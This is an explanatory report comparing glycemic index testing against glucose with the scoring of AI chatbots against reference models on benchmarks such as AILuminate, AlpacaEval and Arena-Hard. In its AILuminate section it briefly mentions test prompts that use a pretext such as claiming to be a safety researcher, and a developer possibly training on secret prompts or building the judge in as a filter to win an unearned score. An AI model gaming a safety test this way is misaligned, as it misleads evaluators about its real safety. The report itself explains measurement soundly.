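# Scoring AI systems against a reference model, compared with the glycemic index

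## How does the glycemic index score a food against a reference?

The glycemic index (GI) of a food is the rise in blood glucose that the food causes, as a percentage of the rise that a fixed reference causes in the same person. The usual reference is 50 g of glucose dissolved in water, which has a GI of 100 by definition. Researchers devised the index in 1981 to help people with diabetes choose foods, and some manufacturers now print it on labels. The 2021 edition of the international GI tables has more than 4,000 entries, 61 percent more than in 2008, according to the American Society for Nutrition's *New edition lists more than 4,000 items*.

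A GI is a relative score because it expresses a food's result only in relation to the reference's result. Absolute scores, such as a blood glucose concentration or the share of a chatbot's answers that break a rule, need no reference. Some evaluations of AI systems also use relative scores, comparing a system's failures with those of one chosen system or counting how often its answers win against that system's answers. Food researchers have spent more than forty years studying how comparable such scores remain when the reference or the evaluator changes. The comparison between the two fields is this report's own analogy, not a finding from either field.

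### Why Jenkins and colleagues introduced the index

From the mid-1970s, several research groups found that equal amounts of carbohydrate in different foods produce quite different blood glucose curves, according to the review *Glycaemic index of foods* (1992). Nutritionists had traditionally believed that blood glucose after a meal depended on whether the carbohydrate was simple (sugars) or complex (starches), as Livia Augustin and Cyril Kendall recall in *ILSI Brazil International Workshop on Functional Foods*. The research groups also realized that the exchange lists people with diabetes used to plan their meals were wrong as a guide to blood glucose, because the lists treat portions with the same amount of carbohydrate as interchangeable.

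The early results were hard to use because nobody could compare them across studies. *The use of different reference foods in determining the glycemic index* (Venn, Kataoka and Mann, 2014) gives two reasons: blood glucose rises by different amounts in people with and without diabetes, and the laboratories had no standard way of testing.

*Glycemic index of foods* (Jenkins, Wolever and colleagues, 1981) expressed each food's effect on blood glucose as a percentage of the effect of glucose itself. Groups of 5 to 10 healthy volunteers ate 62 common foods and sugars, one at a time, after a fast. The researchers tracked each volunteer's blood glucose for two hours and compared the area under the curve with the area after the same amount of carbohydrate taken as glucose. Legumes averaged 31 percent, dairy products 35, fruit 50 and breakfast cereals 65. Foods with more fat or protein caused smaller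 rises. Sugar content had no significant relationship with the rise, which counted against sorting carbohydrates into simple and complex.

The team wanted the numbers to supplement the exchange lists, not replace them. David Jenkins told Atkinson (2011), in *Food for Thought*, that the work mattered because it looked at diet physiologically and not only chemically. The journal accepted the paper without revision, but Jenkins recalled that for a year no reader asked for a reprint.

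### The test, step by step

Laboratories follow a procedure that the International Organization for Standardization set out in *Food products* (2010). Chuwech, Ounjaijean and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Designing Clean-Label Low-Glycemic Foods* that it is still the method for formally classifying a food. For example, Wolever, Meynier and colleagues (2019) used this procedure in *Glycemic Index and Insulinemic Index of Foods* to test six cereal products in Australia, Canada and France.

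The laboratory first weighs out a portion with 50 g of available carbohydrate, which is the carbohydrate that the body absorbs and that can raise blood glucose, so fiber is excluded. In the 2019 study, this portion was 53.5 g of corn flakes but 94.8 g of white bread, which holds much more water. For a bulky food such as fruit, where 50 g of carbohydrate would require an unreasonably large portion, ISO allows 25 g, and the glucose dose is then also reduced to 25 g. The index therefore compares equal amounts of available carbohydrate rather than typical servings.

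The volunteer arrives after at least ten hours without food, no alcohol the evening before and no hard exercise that morning. In the protocol of Wolever and colleagues, a technician pricks a warmed finger ten and five minutes before the meal and averages the two readings to get the fasting glucose level. The volunteer then eats the portion with a glass of water within 12 minutes. More finger pricks follow at 15, 30, 45, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after the first bite.

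Seven points on a graph have to become one number. The laboratory subtracts the fasting level from each reading, which leaves the rise, and then calculates the incremental area under the curve (iAUC). This is the area between the glucose curve and the fasting level over the two hours, ignoring any part below that level. The calculation uses the trapezoidal rule: join neighboring points with straight lines, so that each interval becomes a four-sided strip, and add up the strips. The area of one strip is

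(rise at the start + rise at the end) ÷ 2 × minutes between them.

Blood glucose sometimes dips below the fasting level before the two hours are up. Chuwech and colleagues explain that the laboratory then calculates where the line crosses the fasting level and counts only the area before that point. If glucose is 0.6 above the fasting level at 90 minutes and 0.3 below it at 120, the line crosses 20 minutes into that interval, and the last strip is a triangle with an area of 0.6 × 20 ÷ 2 = 6.

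The same person goes through the same morning with the reference, on at least two and preferably three other days. Volunteers in the 2019 study came nine times: they drank glucose on the first, fifth and ninth visits and ate the six foods in random order in between. The person's score for a food is then

GI = 100 × (iAUC after the food) ÷ (mean iAUC after the reference).

Each person takes extra tests of the reference food because its result is the denominator in all of their scores, and responses vary from day to day. Suppose one person's three glucose tests give areas of 160, 200 and 240. A food with an area of 150 would score 94 against the first test, about 63 against the last, and 75 against the mean. ISO also limits the variation that a laboratory may accept, measured by the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, in percent. The CV for these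 three tests is 20 percent, and the average CV across the volunteers should be no higher than 30 percent.

Last, the laboratory averages the individual scores of at least ten people, leaving out values more than two standard deviations from the mean. Ten is a small sample given how much individual scores vary. In the three laboratories of Wolever and colleagues, different people's scores for the same food had a typical standard deviation of 17.5 to 23.1 points. Dividing that by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 5.5 to 7.3 points for a ten-person mean.

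The official method divides each person's area after the food by their area after glucose, then averages the results, so everyone has equal weight. If one person has an area of 100 after glucose and 80 after a food, and another has 300 and 150, their individual scores are 80 and 50, and the mean is 65. Pooling the areas first would give 230 ÷ 400 × 100, or 57.5, because the person with the larger responses would count for more.

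The final number falls into one of three bands.

| Band | GI | Example from the 2019 study (mean of all volunteers) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 or less | Plain biscuit, 47 |
| Medium | 56 to 69 | White bread, 68 |
| High | 70 or more | Gingerbread, 86 |

### A worked example

The figures below are invented but follow the pattern of a real test. For each time, they show how far one person's blood glucose is above the fasting level, in millimoles per liter (mmol/L), and the area of the strip that ends at that time.

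| Minutes | Rise after glucose | Strip | Rise after food | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 15 | 2.0 | 15.00 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 41.25 | 2.4 | 27.0 |
| 45 | 3.0 | 48.75 | 2.2 | 34.5 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 37.50 | 1.6 | 28.5 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 42.00 | 0.8 | 36.0 |
| 120 | 0 | 12.00 | 0.2 | 15.0 |
| iAUC | | 196.5 | | 150.0 |

The food's score is 100 × 150 ÷ 196.5, which rounds to 76, in the high band.

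If a second person's blood glucose rises exactly twice as far after everything they consume, the areas become 393 for glucose and 300 for the food, and the score is still 76. Someone who looked only at the food's area would conclude that the second person had eaten something twice as potent. Dividing by the glucose area removes this difference, which is why testers also give people glucose on extra mornings.

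### When the reference cancels the person

A doctor who gives many people the same glucose drink learns how each of them handles glucose. The GI test uses the same kind of measurement to compare foods, a contrast that *Global evaluation of the use of glycaemic impact measurements* draws. For the comparison to work, differences between people have to cancel out. Augustin and Kendall give the standard argument in the *ILSI Brazil International Workshop on Functional Foods*: each volunteer is his or her own control, so personal traits such as fitness or how fast food moves through the gut affect both the food's result and the reference's.

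A trait cancels out of the score only if it changes both areas in the same proportion. If fitness instead reduced each area in the worked example by 30 units, the areas would be 120 and 166.5, and the score would fall from 76 to 72.

The exact condition is short. Suppose that

response = (person's sensitivity) × (food's effect).

A person's score for a food is then 100 × (sensitivity × food's effect) ÷ (sensitivity × reference's effect). The sensitivity cancels, leaving 100 × (food's effect) ÷ (reference's effect), which is the same for everybody.

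Some people, though, may respond unusually strongly to one kind of food, such as starch. The formula then needs a third factor:

response = (person's sensitivity) × (food's effect) × (this person's particular response to this food).

Sensitivity still cancels, but the third factor cancels only if it is the same for the food and the reference. Otherwise, the score is multiplied by the ratio of the food's factor to the reference's. If a person has an ordinary response to glucose but responds to the example food 20 percent more than their general sensitivity predicts, their score for the food would be 92 instead of 76. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would not help, because they would all shift the average in the same direction.

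Both outcomes occurred in one experiment. Venn and colleagues gave glucose, sucrose (table sugar) and several kinds of rice to 31 people of European and 32 of Chinese descent in New Zealand. The Chinese group had larger responses to everything. Its mean area was 36 percent larger than the European group's after glucose and 41 percent larger after sucrose. Because those differences were similar, dividing by the glucose area nearly removed them, and sucrose scored 60 in one group and 62 in the other. After jasmine rice, the Chinese group's area was 61 percent larger, so dividing by the glucose area removed only part of the difference. The same rice, cooked in the same way, scored 68 among the Europeans, which is medium GI, and 80 among the Chinese, which is high GI.

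Venn and colleagues suspected that the groups digest starch at different rates, which a drink of pure glucose cannot reveal because it contains no starch to digest. They had measured amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch, in the volunteers' saliva, and it did not explain the gap. Most starch digestion happens further down, in the small intestine, so the idea survives without being confirmed. (Whether a starchy reference would work better is a separate matter.)

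Wolever and colleagues hold the opposite view. They accept that age, sex, body weight, ethnicity and insulin resistance all change how far blood glucose rises, but they cite earlier studies to argue that none of these changes a food's GI. Some of their own data fit this view. Averaged over the six foods and glucose, the area was 144 in one laboratory, 159 in another and 187 in the third, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while the foods' average GI was 63, 66 and 63. But all the volunteers were lean, aged 18 to 35 and sensitive to insulin, so the study was unlikely to detect any effect of age or insulin resistance. Venn and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which GI did not differ between lean people, obese people and people with diabetes. Most likely, the simple two-factor formula holds well for some differences between people, even large ones, and fails for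 others.

In *Individual variations in glycemic responses to carbohydrates and underlying metabolic physiology* (2025), 55 people wore continuous glucose monitors and ate seven carbohydrate meals, each more than once. Rice raised blood glucose the most on average, but not for everyone. People who responded most to potatoes tended to be insulin resistant, and people who responded most to grapes tended to be insulin sensitive. The strongest responders to rice were more likely to be Asian, which agrees with the New Zealand result. When two people rank the same foods differently, a single sensitivity figure for each person can't explain the difference, and dividing by a shared reference food won't make their scores match.

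The size of these personal factors is harder to estimate. *Toward an Evidence-Based Definition and Classification of Carbohydrate Food Quality* cites a study of 800 people in which the GI of bread differed up to fivefold between the bottom and the top tenth of participants. Part of that spread is probably noise. In the three laboratories of Wolever and colleagues, when the same person took the same glucose drink on different days, the area under the curve varied with a CV of 18 to 30 percent, and a ratio of two such measurements is noisier than either one. Averaging over ten people reduces this noise but not a real difference between groups, like the one for jasmine rice.

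### From foods to AI models

Here, an AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write an answer to a written input, called a prompt. A judge is the person or AI model that decides which of two answers is better, or whether an answer breaks a rule. A reference model is the AI model that evaluators score all the others against, as nutritionists score foods against glucose. Papers also call it the anchor or the baseline. The judge corresponds to the person who eats the food. If a judge finds twice as many failures in every model, the ratio of failures between two models stays the same, but it changes if the judge is strict about only one style of answer.

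## How are AI systems scored against a reference model?

Evaluators score AI systems against a reference model in three common ways. They divide a system's failure rate by the reference model's, count how often a judge prefers the system's answers to the reference model's, or fit ratings to many comparisons and fix the scale using one or two named models. Dividing failure rates is the method most like the glycemic index.

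### Dividing one failure rate by another

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from the nonprofit MLCommons. In version 1.0, testers give a chatbot prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted answers, and a judge counts the answers that break a written standard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

The standard covers 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, are hazards only in some products. The standard does not ban whole topics. A chatbot may describe a violent crime, for instance, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Medical or legal advice without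 a disclaimer breaks the standard, even if the advice is correct.

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and the system answers each one once, with no follow-up. Three suppliers wrote the prompts to imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. One asks outright, while the other knows a little about AI safety and offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret because a developer who had them could train a system to handle those prompts without making it much safer in general. Developers can practice on a separate set of 12,000 prompts.

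A group of AI models judges the answers, because people would take a long time to read so many and would struggle to judge them consistently. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three human raters had each marked as violating or not, using the majority's verdict. It does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could then build the same judge into a chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score for an imperfect system.

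The score takes two steps:

violation rate = 100 × (violating answers) ÷ (all answers)

relative score = (system's violation rate) ÷ (reference's violation rate)

MLCommons then turns the result into a grade, both overall and for each hazard.

| Grade | Condition | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | Absolute |
| Very Good | Relative score of 0.5 or less | Relative |
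| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | Relative |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | Relative |
| Poor | 3 or more | Relative |

Suppose the reference model gives 240 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts, a rate of 2 percent. A system with 96 violating answers has a rate of 0.8 percent and a relative score of 0.4, which is Very Good. A system with 480 would score 2, which is Fair. To be Excellent, a system may give at most 12 violating answers, regardless of the reference model's rate. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately set that target beyond what systems achieved at the time.

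The threshold for Excellent is fixed, while the threshold for Very Good depends on the reference model, so the two can coincide. If the reference's violation rate fell to 0.2 percent, half of it would be 0.1 percent, and every system that qualified as Very Good would also qualify as Excellent.

MLCommons builds the reference from the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights, meaning that outsiders can download the model, and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The worse of the two systems' results becomes the reference's result. Both models therefore earn at least a Good, which shows that developers with modest means can reach that grade. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists the small models Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct as Good,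 and Mistral Large with a filter on its output as Very Good.

MLCommons picks the worse reference result separately for each hazard and for the total, so the hazard grades and the overall grade can disagree. For example, in a test with only two hazards, one reference model might give 10 violating answers on the first hazard and 40 on the second, while the other gives 30 and 15. The reference figures are then 30 and 40 for the hazards and 50 for the total, which is the higher of the two models' totals. A system with 15 and 20 violating answers scores 0.5 on each hazard, which is graded Very Good, but its total of 35 gives an overall score of 0.7, which is graded Good.

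### How sure is a grade?

Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a system's score. The system might do better or worse on another set of prompts, it can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and the judge makes mistakes. They found that the judge's mistakes were the largest source, and they use them to calculate an error band, which runs from the lowest to the highest score a system could have, given how often the judge misses violations and raises false alarms. A band can span several grades, so a system that MLCommons grades as Fair might deserve a Good or a Poor.

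MLCommons tuned the judge to miss as few violations as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, so it probably overstates violation rates. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters much less for the grades, because the judge overstates the reference's rate too. But the error cancels only if it changes both rates in the same proportion, as with one person's responses to food and glucose.

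For example, suppose that the reference model actually violates the standard on 2 percent of prompts and a system does so on 1 percent, so the system's true relative score is 0.5. If the judge also flags 1 percent of all safe answers by mistake, the measured rates become 2.98 and 1.99 percent. The relative score rises to 0.67, and the system's grade drops from Very Good to Good. Such false alarms move every system's relative score toward 1, the reference model's own score. For a system with a true rate of 6 percent, the relative score would fall from 3 to 2.3, and the grade would improve from Poor to Fair.

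The real judge's errors may distort the scores less than that. Ghosh and colleagues report that the error bands widen as systems get worse, which suggests that false alarms rise with violations instead of adding a fixed amount to every rate.

Chance also affects the hazard grades more than the overall grade. If the reference violated the standard on 0.5 percent of prompts, it would give about 60 violating answers in the whole test and about 5 in a typical hazard. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, so the CV would be about 13 percent for the whole test and 45 percent for one hazard. The hazard figure is above ISO's 30 percent limit for GI reference tests.

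### Counting wins against one model

A violation rate needs a rule that answers can break. No such rule exists for a short story or a travel plan, but a judge can still say which of two answers is better. Evaluators therefore give the same prompts to a model and to a reference model, have a judge compare each pair of answers, and calculate the win rate:

win rate = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (all prompts)

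If a model wins on 420 of 750 prompts, ties on 60 and loses on 270, its win rate is 100 × (420 + 30) ÷ 750, or 60 percent.

AlpacaEval is a well-known benchmark of this type with 805 fixed prompts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, is both the reference model and the judge. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts would give a win rate of 60 percent. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the software shuffles the order of the two answers, since a judge may favor whichever comes first, and counts identical answers as half a win for each model.

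A reference model scores exactly 50 percent against itself. If two models swap roles, the win rate becomes 100 minus its old value. For example, if a model has a win rate of 30 percent against the reference model, the reference model would have a win rate of 70 percent against that model.

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. An AI model rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as whether it was specific or required expert knowledge. The researchers discarded low-rated prompts and drew 500 from the rest, two from each of 250 topics. For each prompt, the judge first writes its own solution and then picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for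 the other. It then repeats the comparison with the order of the answers swapped, so testing one model takes 1,000 judgments. Version 2.0 has 500 prompts on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, and 250 on creative writing.

Evaluators use a single reference model mainly to save money. M models form M × (M − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the cost of comparing every pair grows roughly with the square of the number of models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared all 231 pairs among 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, which took 173,250 comparisons for each judge. Comparing 21 of the models with the remaining one would have taken 15,750. With 44 models, comparing every pair would take about four times as many comparisons, while using one reference model would take about twice as many.

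The saving is just as large when a new model comes out. It needs one round of comparisons with the reference model, but a full tournament would pair it with every model already on the list, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out. Li and colleagues put the price of testing one model on the first version of Arena-Hard at $20. The shortcut relies on transitivity, because evaluators infer from two results against the reference model how two other models would fare against each other. (How well that works is the subject of a later section.)

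Judges also tend to prefer long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 percent. When they asked for as much detail as possible, its win rate was 64.3 percent. The same model wrote all the answers, so most of that difference reflects style.

The correction for length uses a fitted formula that predicts the judge's preference from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length between that answer and the reference model's, and the prompt's difficulty for the reference model. Setting the difference in length to zero estimates the win rate for equally long answers. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's results ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the reference model's, rose from 29.0 to 40.4 percent. GI laboratories deal with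 a similar problem before the test by weighing out portions with equal amounts of carbohydrate.

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024, according to Klu's glossary entry *What is AlpacaEval?*, so it includes none of the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

### Fitting ratings to many comparisons

Chatbot Arena has no fixed reference model, because its visitors vote on many different pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains why simply averaging each model's win rates would be unfair: a model that had faced weak opponents would look stronger than one that had faced good ones. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each AI model one strength number and predicts the result of any pairing from two of those numbers. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

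probability that A beats B = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b),

where e is about 2.718. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most likely.

Suppose A beats B on 75 percent of prompts, and B beats C on 75 percent. Each result gives odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a difference in strength of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. A is then 2.20 stronger than C, so its predicted odds of beating C are 9 to 1, a win rate of 90 percent, even though A and C were never compared directly. The method therefore needs far fewer comparisons than a full tournament, but it depends on assumptions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists an unbiased choice of pairings, transitivity, and a chain of comparisons that connects every model to every other.

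Only differences between strengths affect the predictions. Adding 5 to every strength leaves all the probabilities as they were, so someone has to decide where the scale starts, usually by giving one named model a fixed value. Many leaderboards also stretch the numbers into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, Xu and colleagues explain, the formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

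A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and the 75 percent win rate in the example corresponds to a lead of about 191 points.

A current example is GDPval-AA v2.1, in which AI models carry out 220 professional tasks and a panel of judges compares their work in pairs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the rating of the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum setting, at 1600. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking with 1866, give or take 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Its 266-point lead over the reference model cannot safely be converted into a win rate with the formula above, because Artificial Analysis rescales the ratings.

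Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office projects, and fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 (medium setting) at 1,000. To include the test in its overall index, the firm subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 therefore gets 0.25, and a model rated 1,500 gets 0.5. These figures are rescaled ratings, though they could be mistaken for the share of tasks completed.

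Some scales use two named models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, rather than votes between pairs of models, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Epoch AI warns that values on this scale are meaningful only in comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.93, with an uncertainty range from 146.57 to 152.57. GPT-5 has a score of exactly 150 and no range because its value is fixed by definition. The uncertainty about GPT-5's own results is instead included in the distances between GPT-5 and the other models.

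### How close is the likeness to the glycemic index?

The parts of a GI test have counterparts in all three methods, except for the most important measurement.

| GI test | AILuminate | Win rate | Fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Chatbot | AI model | AI model |
| Glucose | Worse result of two small open-weight models | One reference model | One or two named models |
| Portion with 50 g of carbohydrate | Same 12,000 prompts | Same 750 or 805 prompts | Tasks or prompts, not always the same |
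| Person who eats | Group of AI models | Usually one AI model | People, AI models or automatic tests |
| Blood sample | Verdict on one answer | Preference between two answers | Preference or test result |
| Area under the curve (iAUC) | Violation rate | None | None in pairwise voting |
| Reference scores 100 | Reference scores 1 | Reference scores 50% | Reference scores whatever the evaluators choose |

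AILuminate is the closest match to the glycemic index (GI). The judge measures violations by the system and by the reference, and the score is the system's amount divided by the reference's. Zero means no violating answers in AILuminate and no rise in blood glucose in the GI, so a relative score of 2 means twice as many violations as the reference, just as a GI of 50 means half the rise that glucose causes.

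GI laboratories average individual scores, but MLCommons combines the verdicts of its AI judges before calculating one ratio, so the score doesn't show whether they disagreed. MLCommons also adds up the violations from all hazards before dividing, so hazards with many violations count for more. If a single reference model gave 10 violating answers on one hazard and 40 on another, and a system gave 20 and 40, the system's scores on the two hazards would be 2 and 1. The mean of those scores is 1.5, which would be rated Fair, but the pooled score is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, which is rated Good.

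A win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers a system's answer to the reference model's. The judge decides only which answer is better, not how good each one is, so a win rate can't be a ratio of two measurements the way a GI is. A nutritionist could use the same method by giving people a food and glucose on many pairs of mornings and counting how often the food raised blood glucose more. The plain biscuits and white bread that Wolever and colleagues tested would both raise it less than glucose in most pairs, so the count would obscure the 21-point difference between their GIs.

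The win rate also stops at 0 and 100 percent, whereas a GI can go above 100. Once a model wins on every prompt, further improvement cannot raise its score. A win rate of 80 percent doesn't mean that a model is 80 percent better than the reference model, or four times as good, because the win rate doesn't measure how much better each answer is. A careful judge would give a model 100 percent if its answers were slightly better on every prompt, but only 50 percent if they were far better on half the prompts and slightly worse on the rest.

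Fitted ratings have no upper limit and no natural zero, so the percentage difference between two ratings doesn't measure how much better one model is. A rating of 1866 is 17 percent higher than one of 1600, but the same lead would be 44 percent if Artificial Analysis had fixed the reference model at 600 instead of 1600. The GI has a fixed zero, so one reference sets the whole scale. Epoch AI needs two named models because it has to choose both the starting point and the size of a point.

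A judge's general habits can cancel out of win rates and fitted ratings by subtraction, rather than by division as in the glycemic index. If a generous judge raises both answers' scores by the same amount, the difference between them and the verdict stay the same. A preference for long answers cancels only when both answers are equally long. In that respect, it resembles the Chinese volunteers' stronger response to jasmine rice in the study by Venn and colleagues.

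## Do food scores change when the reference is bread or rice instead of glucose?

Yes, replacing glucose with bread or rice changes every food's score. Most of this is a change of scale, so multiplying all the scores by one number largely reverses it. But the right multiplier differs between groups of people, so a converted score doesn't always match the score from a test against glucose.

### Why white bread became a second reference

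Glucose is a single chemical, so every laboratory can use the same reference. But people rarely eat it by itself, and *Glycaemic index methodology* (Brouns, Bjorck and colleagues, 2005) reports that a concentrated glucose drink on an empty stomach makes some volunteers nauseous. Supporters of white bread argued that an ordinary starchy food was a more realistic standard. In *The glycemic index* (1990), Wolever, who had helped introduce the index, described it as a comparison with white bread.

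Bread recipes vary, which is a drawback in a reference food. Brouns and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this point. In one comparison of laboratories, scores for locally bought bread varied no more than scores for foods from a single supplier, but French baguettes have scored differently from other white bread. Some researchers used a local staple instead because it supplied much of the carbohydrate in people's diets. Brouns and colleagues counted ten references in the 2002 edition of the international tables, including potato, chapati and rice, although more than 90 percent of the studies used glucose or white bread.

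### Converting between the scales

For one person, a food's score against bread and its score against glucose have the same numerator, the area after the food. Only the denominator differs, so the conversion is

GI against glucose = (GI against bread) × (bread's own GI against glucose) ÷ 100.

White bread has a GI of about 70 on the glucose scale, so multiplying by 0.7 converts a score from the bread scale to the glucose scale, and multiplying by 1.43 converts it back. *The role of the glycemic index in food choice*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, accepts either reference and rounds 1.43 to 1.4.

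*International Tables of Glycemic Index and Glycemic Load Values* (Atkinson, Foster-Powell and Brand-Miller, 2008) listed scores on the glucose and bread scales in separate columns, but recommended the glucose scale for final reporting "to avoid confusion". *International tables of glycemic index and glycemic load values 2021* (Atkinson, Brand-Miller and colleagues, 2021) lists only glucose-scale scores and converts bread-based scores by multiplying them by 0.71.

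ISO's standard still lets laboratories test against white bread or another food of consistent composition, provided that they have established that food's GI relative to glucose. They must convert the final score to the glucose scale. White bread has a GI of 71 on that scale, so a food that raises blood glucose 80 percent as much as white bread gets a GI of 80 × 0.71, or about 57. ISO confirmed the standard in 2021 and began another periodic review in July 2026.

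The choice of conversion factor can change a food's category when its score is near a cutoff. A food that scores 79 against bread converts to 55 with a factor of 0.70, which is low GI, and to 56 with 0.71, which is medium. The 2008 tables list an average GI of 75 for white bread, and a factor of 0.75 would put the same food at 59.

Mixing up the scales causes larger errors. FAO's example calculates the GI of a breakfast using scores from the bread scale. The table below converts those scores to the glucose scale with the factor of 0.71. It also shows how a reader would classify the foods by applying the usual glucose-scale bands to the unconverted scores.

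| Food | Bread = 100 | Glucose = 100 | Mistaken band | Correct band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 100 | 71 | High | High |
| Sucrose | 87 | 62 | High | Medium |
| Orange juice | 74 | 53 | High | Low |
| Cereal | 72 | 51 | High | Low |
| Milk | 39 | 28 | Low | Low |

Readers can also mistakenly convert a score that is already on the glucose scale. The 2021 tables by Atkinson and colleagues give every score on that scale, but they also list the reference each laboratory used. They list "bread" as the reference for an Australian banana, oat and honey muffin with a GI of 65. A reader who multiplied 65 by 0.71 again would get 46 and move the muffin from medium to low.

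### Testing the same people against two references

Published tables make it hard to tell whether changing the reference does more than rescale food scores, because other test conditions change too. Coca-Cola has a GI of 53 in an Australian test against bread and 73 in an Italian test against glucose. The reference may not explain this difference, since the same Australian laboratory tested lemonade against glucose in the same year and got 54.

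Venn and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same people both references. Their 31 European and 32 Chinese volunteers had glucose and jasmine rice twice each. They also had a sucrose drink and four other kinds of rice once each. The researchers could then score every food against either glucose or jasmine rice.

| Food | European, glucose = 100 | Chinese, glucose = 100 | European, jasmine = 100 | Chinese, jasmine = 100 |
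|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmine rice | 68 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Brown rice | 65 | 78 | 95 | 97 |
| Basmati rice | 57 | 67 | 84 | 83 |
| Parboiled rice | 57 | 72 | 83 | 89 |
| Doongara rice | 55 | 67 | 81 | 83 |
| Sucrose | 60 | 62 | 88 | 78 |

When glucose was the reference, every rice scored 10 to 15 points higher in the Chinese group, and the difference was statistically significant for jasmine, parboiled and Doongara. When jasmine rice was the reference, the groups' scores for the other four kinds differed by only 1 to 6 points, and none of the differences was significant.

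This happens because the Chinese group's areas under the curve were 59 to 73 percent larger than the European group's after the five kinds of rice, a wider gap than after glucose or sucrose. Dividing the area for one rice by the area for another nearly cancels this gap, since both are larger by about the same proportion.

Venn and colleagues found the same pattern for age when they tested two breakfast cereals, cornflakes and Sustain, in 20 people aged 19 to 32 and 60 people aged 56 to 86. Against glucose, cornflakes scored 64 in the younger group and 81 in the older one. Sustain scored 56 and 66, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When the researchers used Sustain as the reference, cornflakes scored 115 and 120, which did not differ significantly. The older group's areas under the blood glucose curve were 57 percent larger than the younger group's after glucose, but about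 twice as large after either cereal.

Glucose was the better reference for sugar. The groups' scores for sucrose differed by 2 points when the reference was glucose and by 10 when it was jasmine rice. The 10-point difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect from the areas. Venn and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which white bread scored 66 among white volunteers and 78 among others, while scores for cookies and fruit bars, whose carbohydrate was mostly sugar, showed no ethnic difference.

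The researchers concluded that glucose may suit sugary foods, while starchy foods may need a starchy reference. That would leave nutritionists with two scales, but using a single reference for all foods would only change which food's scores differ between the groups. When the reference is glucose, the groups have different scores for rice. Switching to jasmine rice sets its score at 100 in both groups by definition, so the difference in how they respond to starch shows up in the score for sugar instead.

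### Why one conversion factor doesn't fit everyone

The factor for converting from the jasmine scale to the glucose scale is jasmine rice's GI divided by 100. Venn and colleagues calculated it for each person and then averaged it within each group. The average was 0.7 for the Europeans (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.76) and 0.8 for the Chinese (0.72 to 0.90), a statistically significant difference (P = 0.038).

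The 2021 tables of Atkinson and colleagues use a factor of 0.82 to convert scores from a Japanese study that took white rice as its reference. Glucose scored 122 against the rice in that study, and 100 ÷ 122 is 0.82. This factor is close to the one for the Chinese volunteers but would be wrong for the Europeans. It would convert their score for Doongara rice from 81 on the jasmine scale to 66, which is medium GI, although their actual score against glucose was 55, which is low.

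A compromise factor of 0.74 would convert Doongara's scores of 81 in the European group and 83 in the Chinese group to 60 and 61. The European score would then be 5 points above the one measured against glucose, and the Chinese score 6 points below, even though the two converted scores would look consistent with each other.

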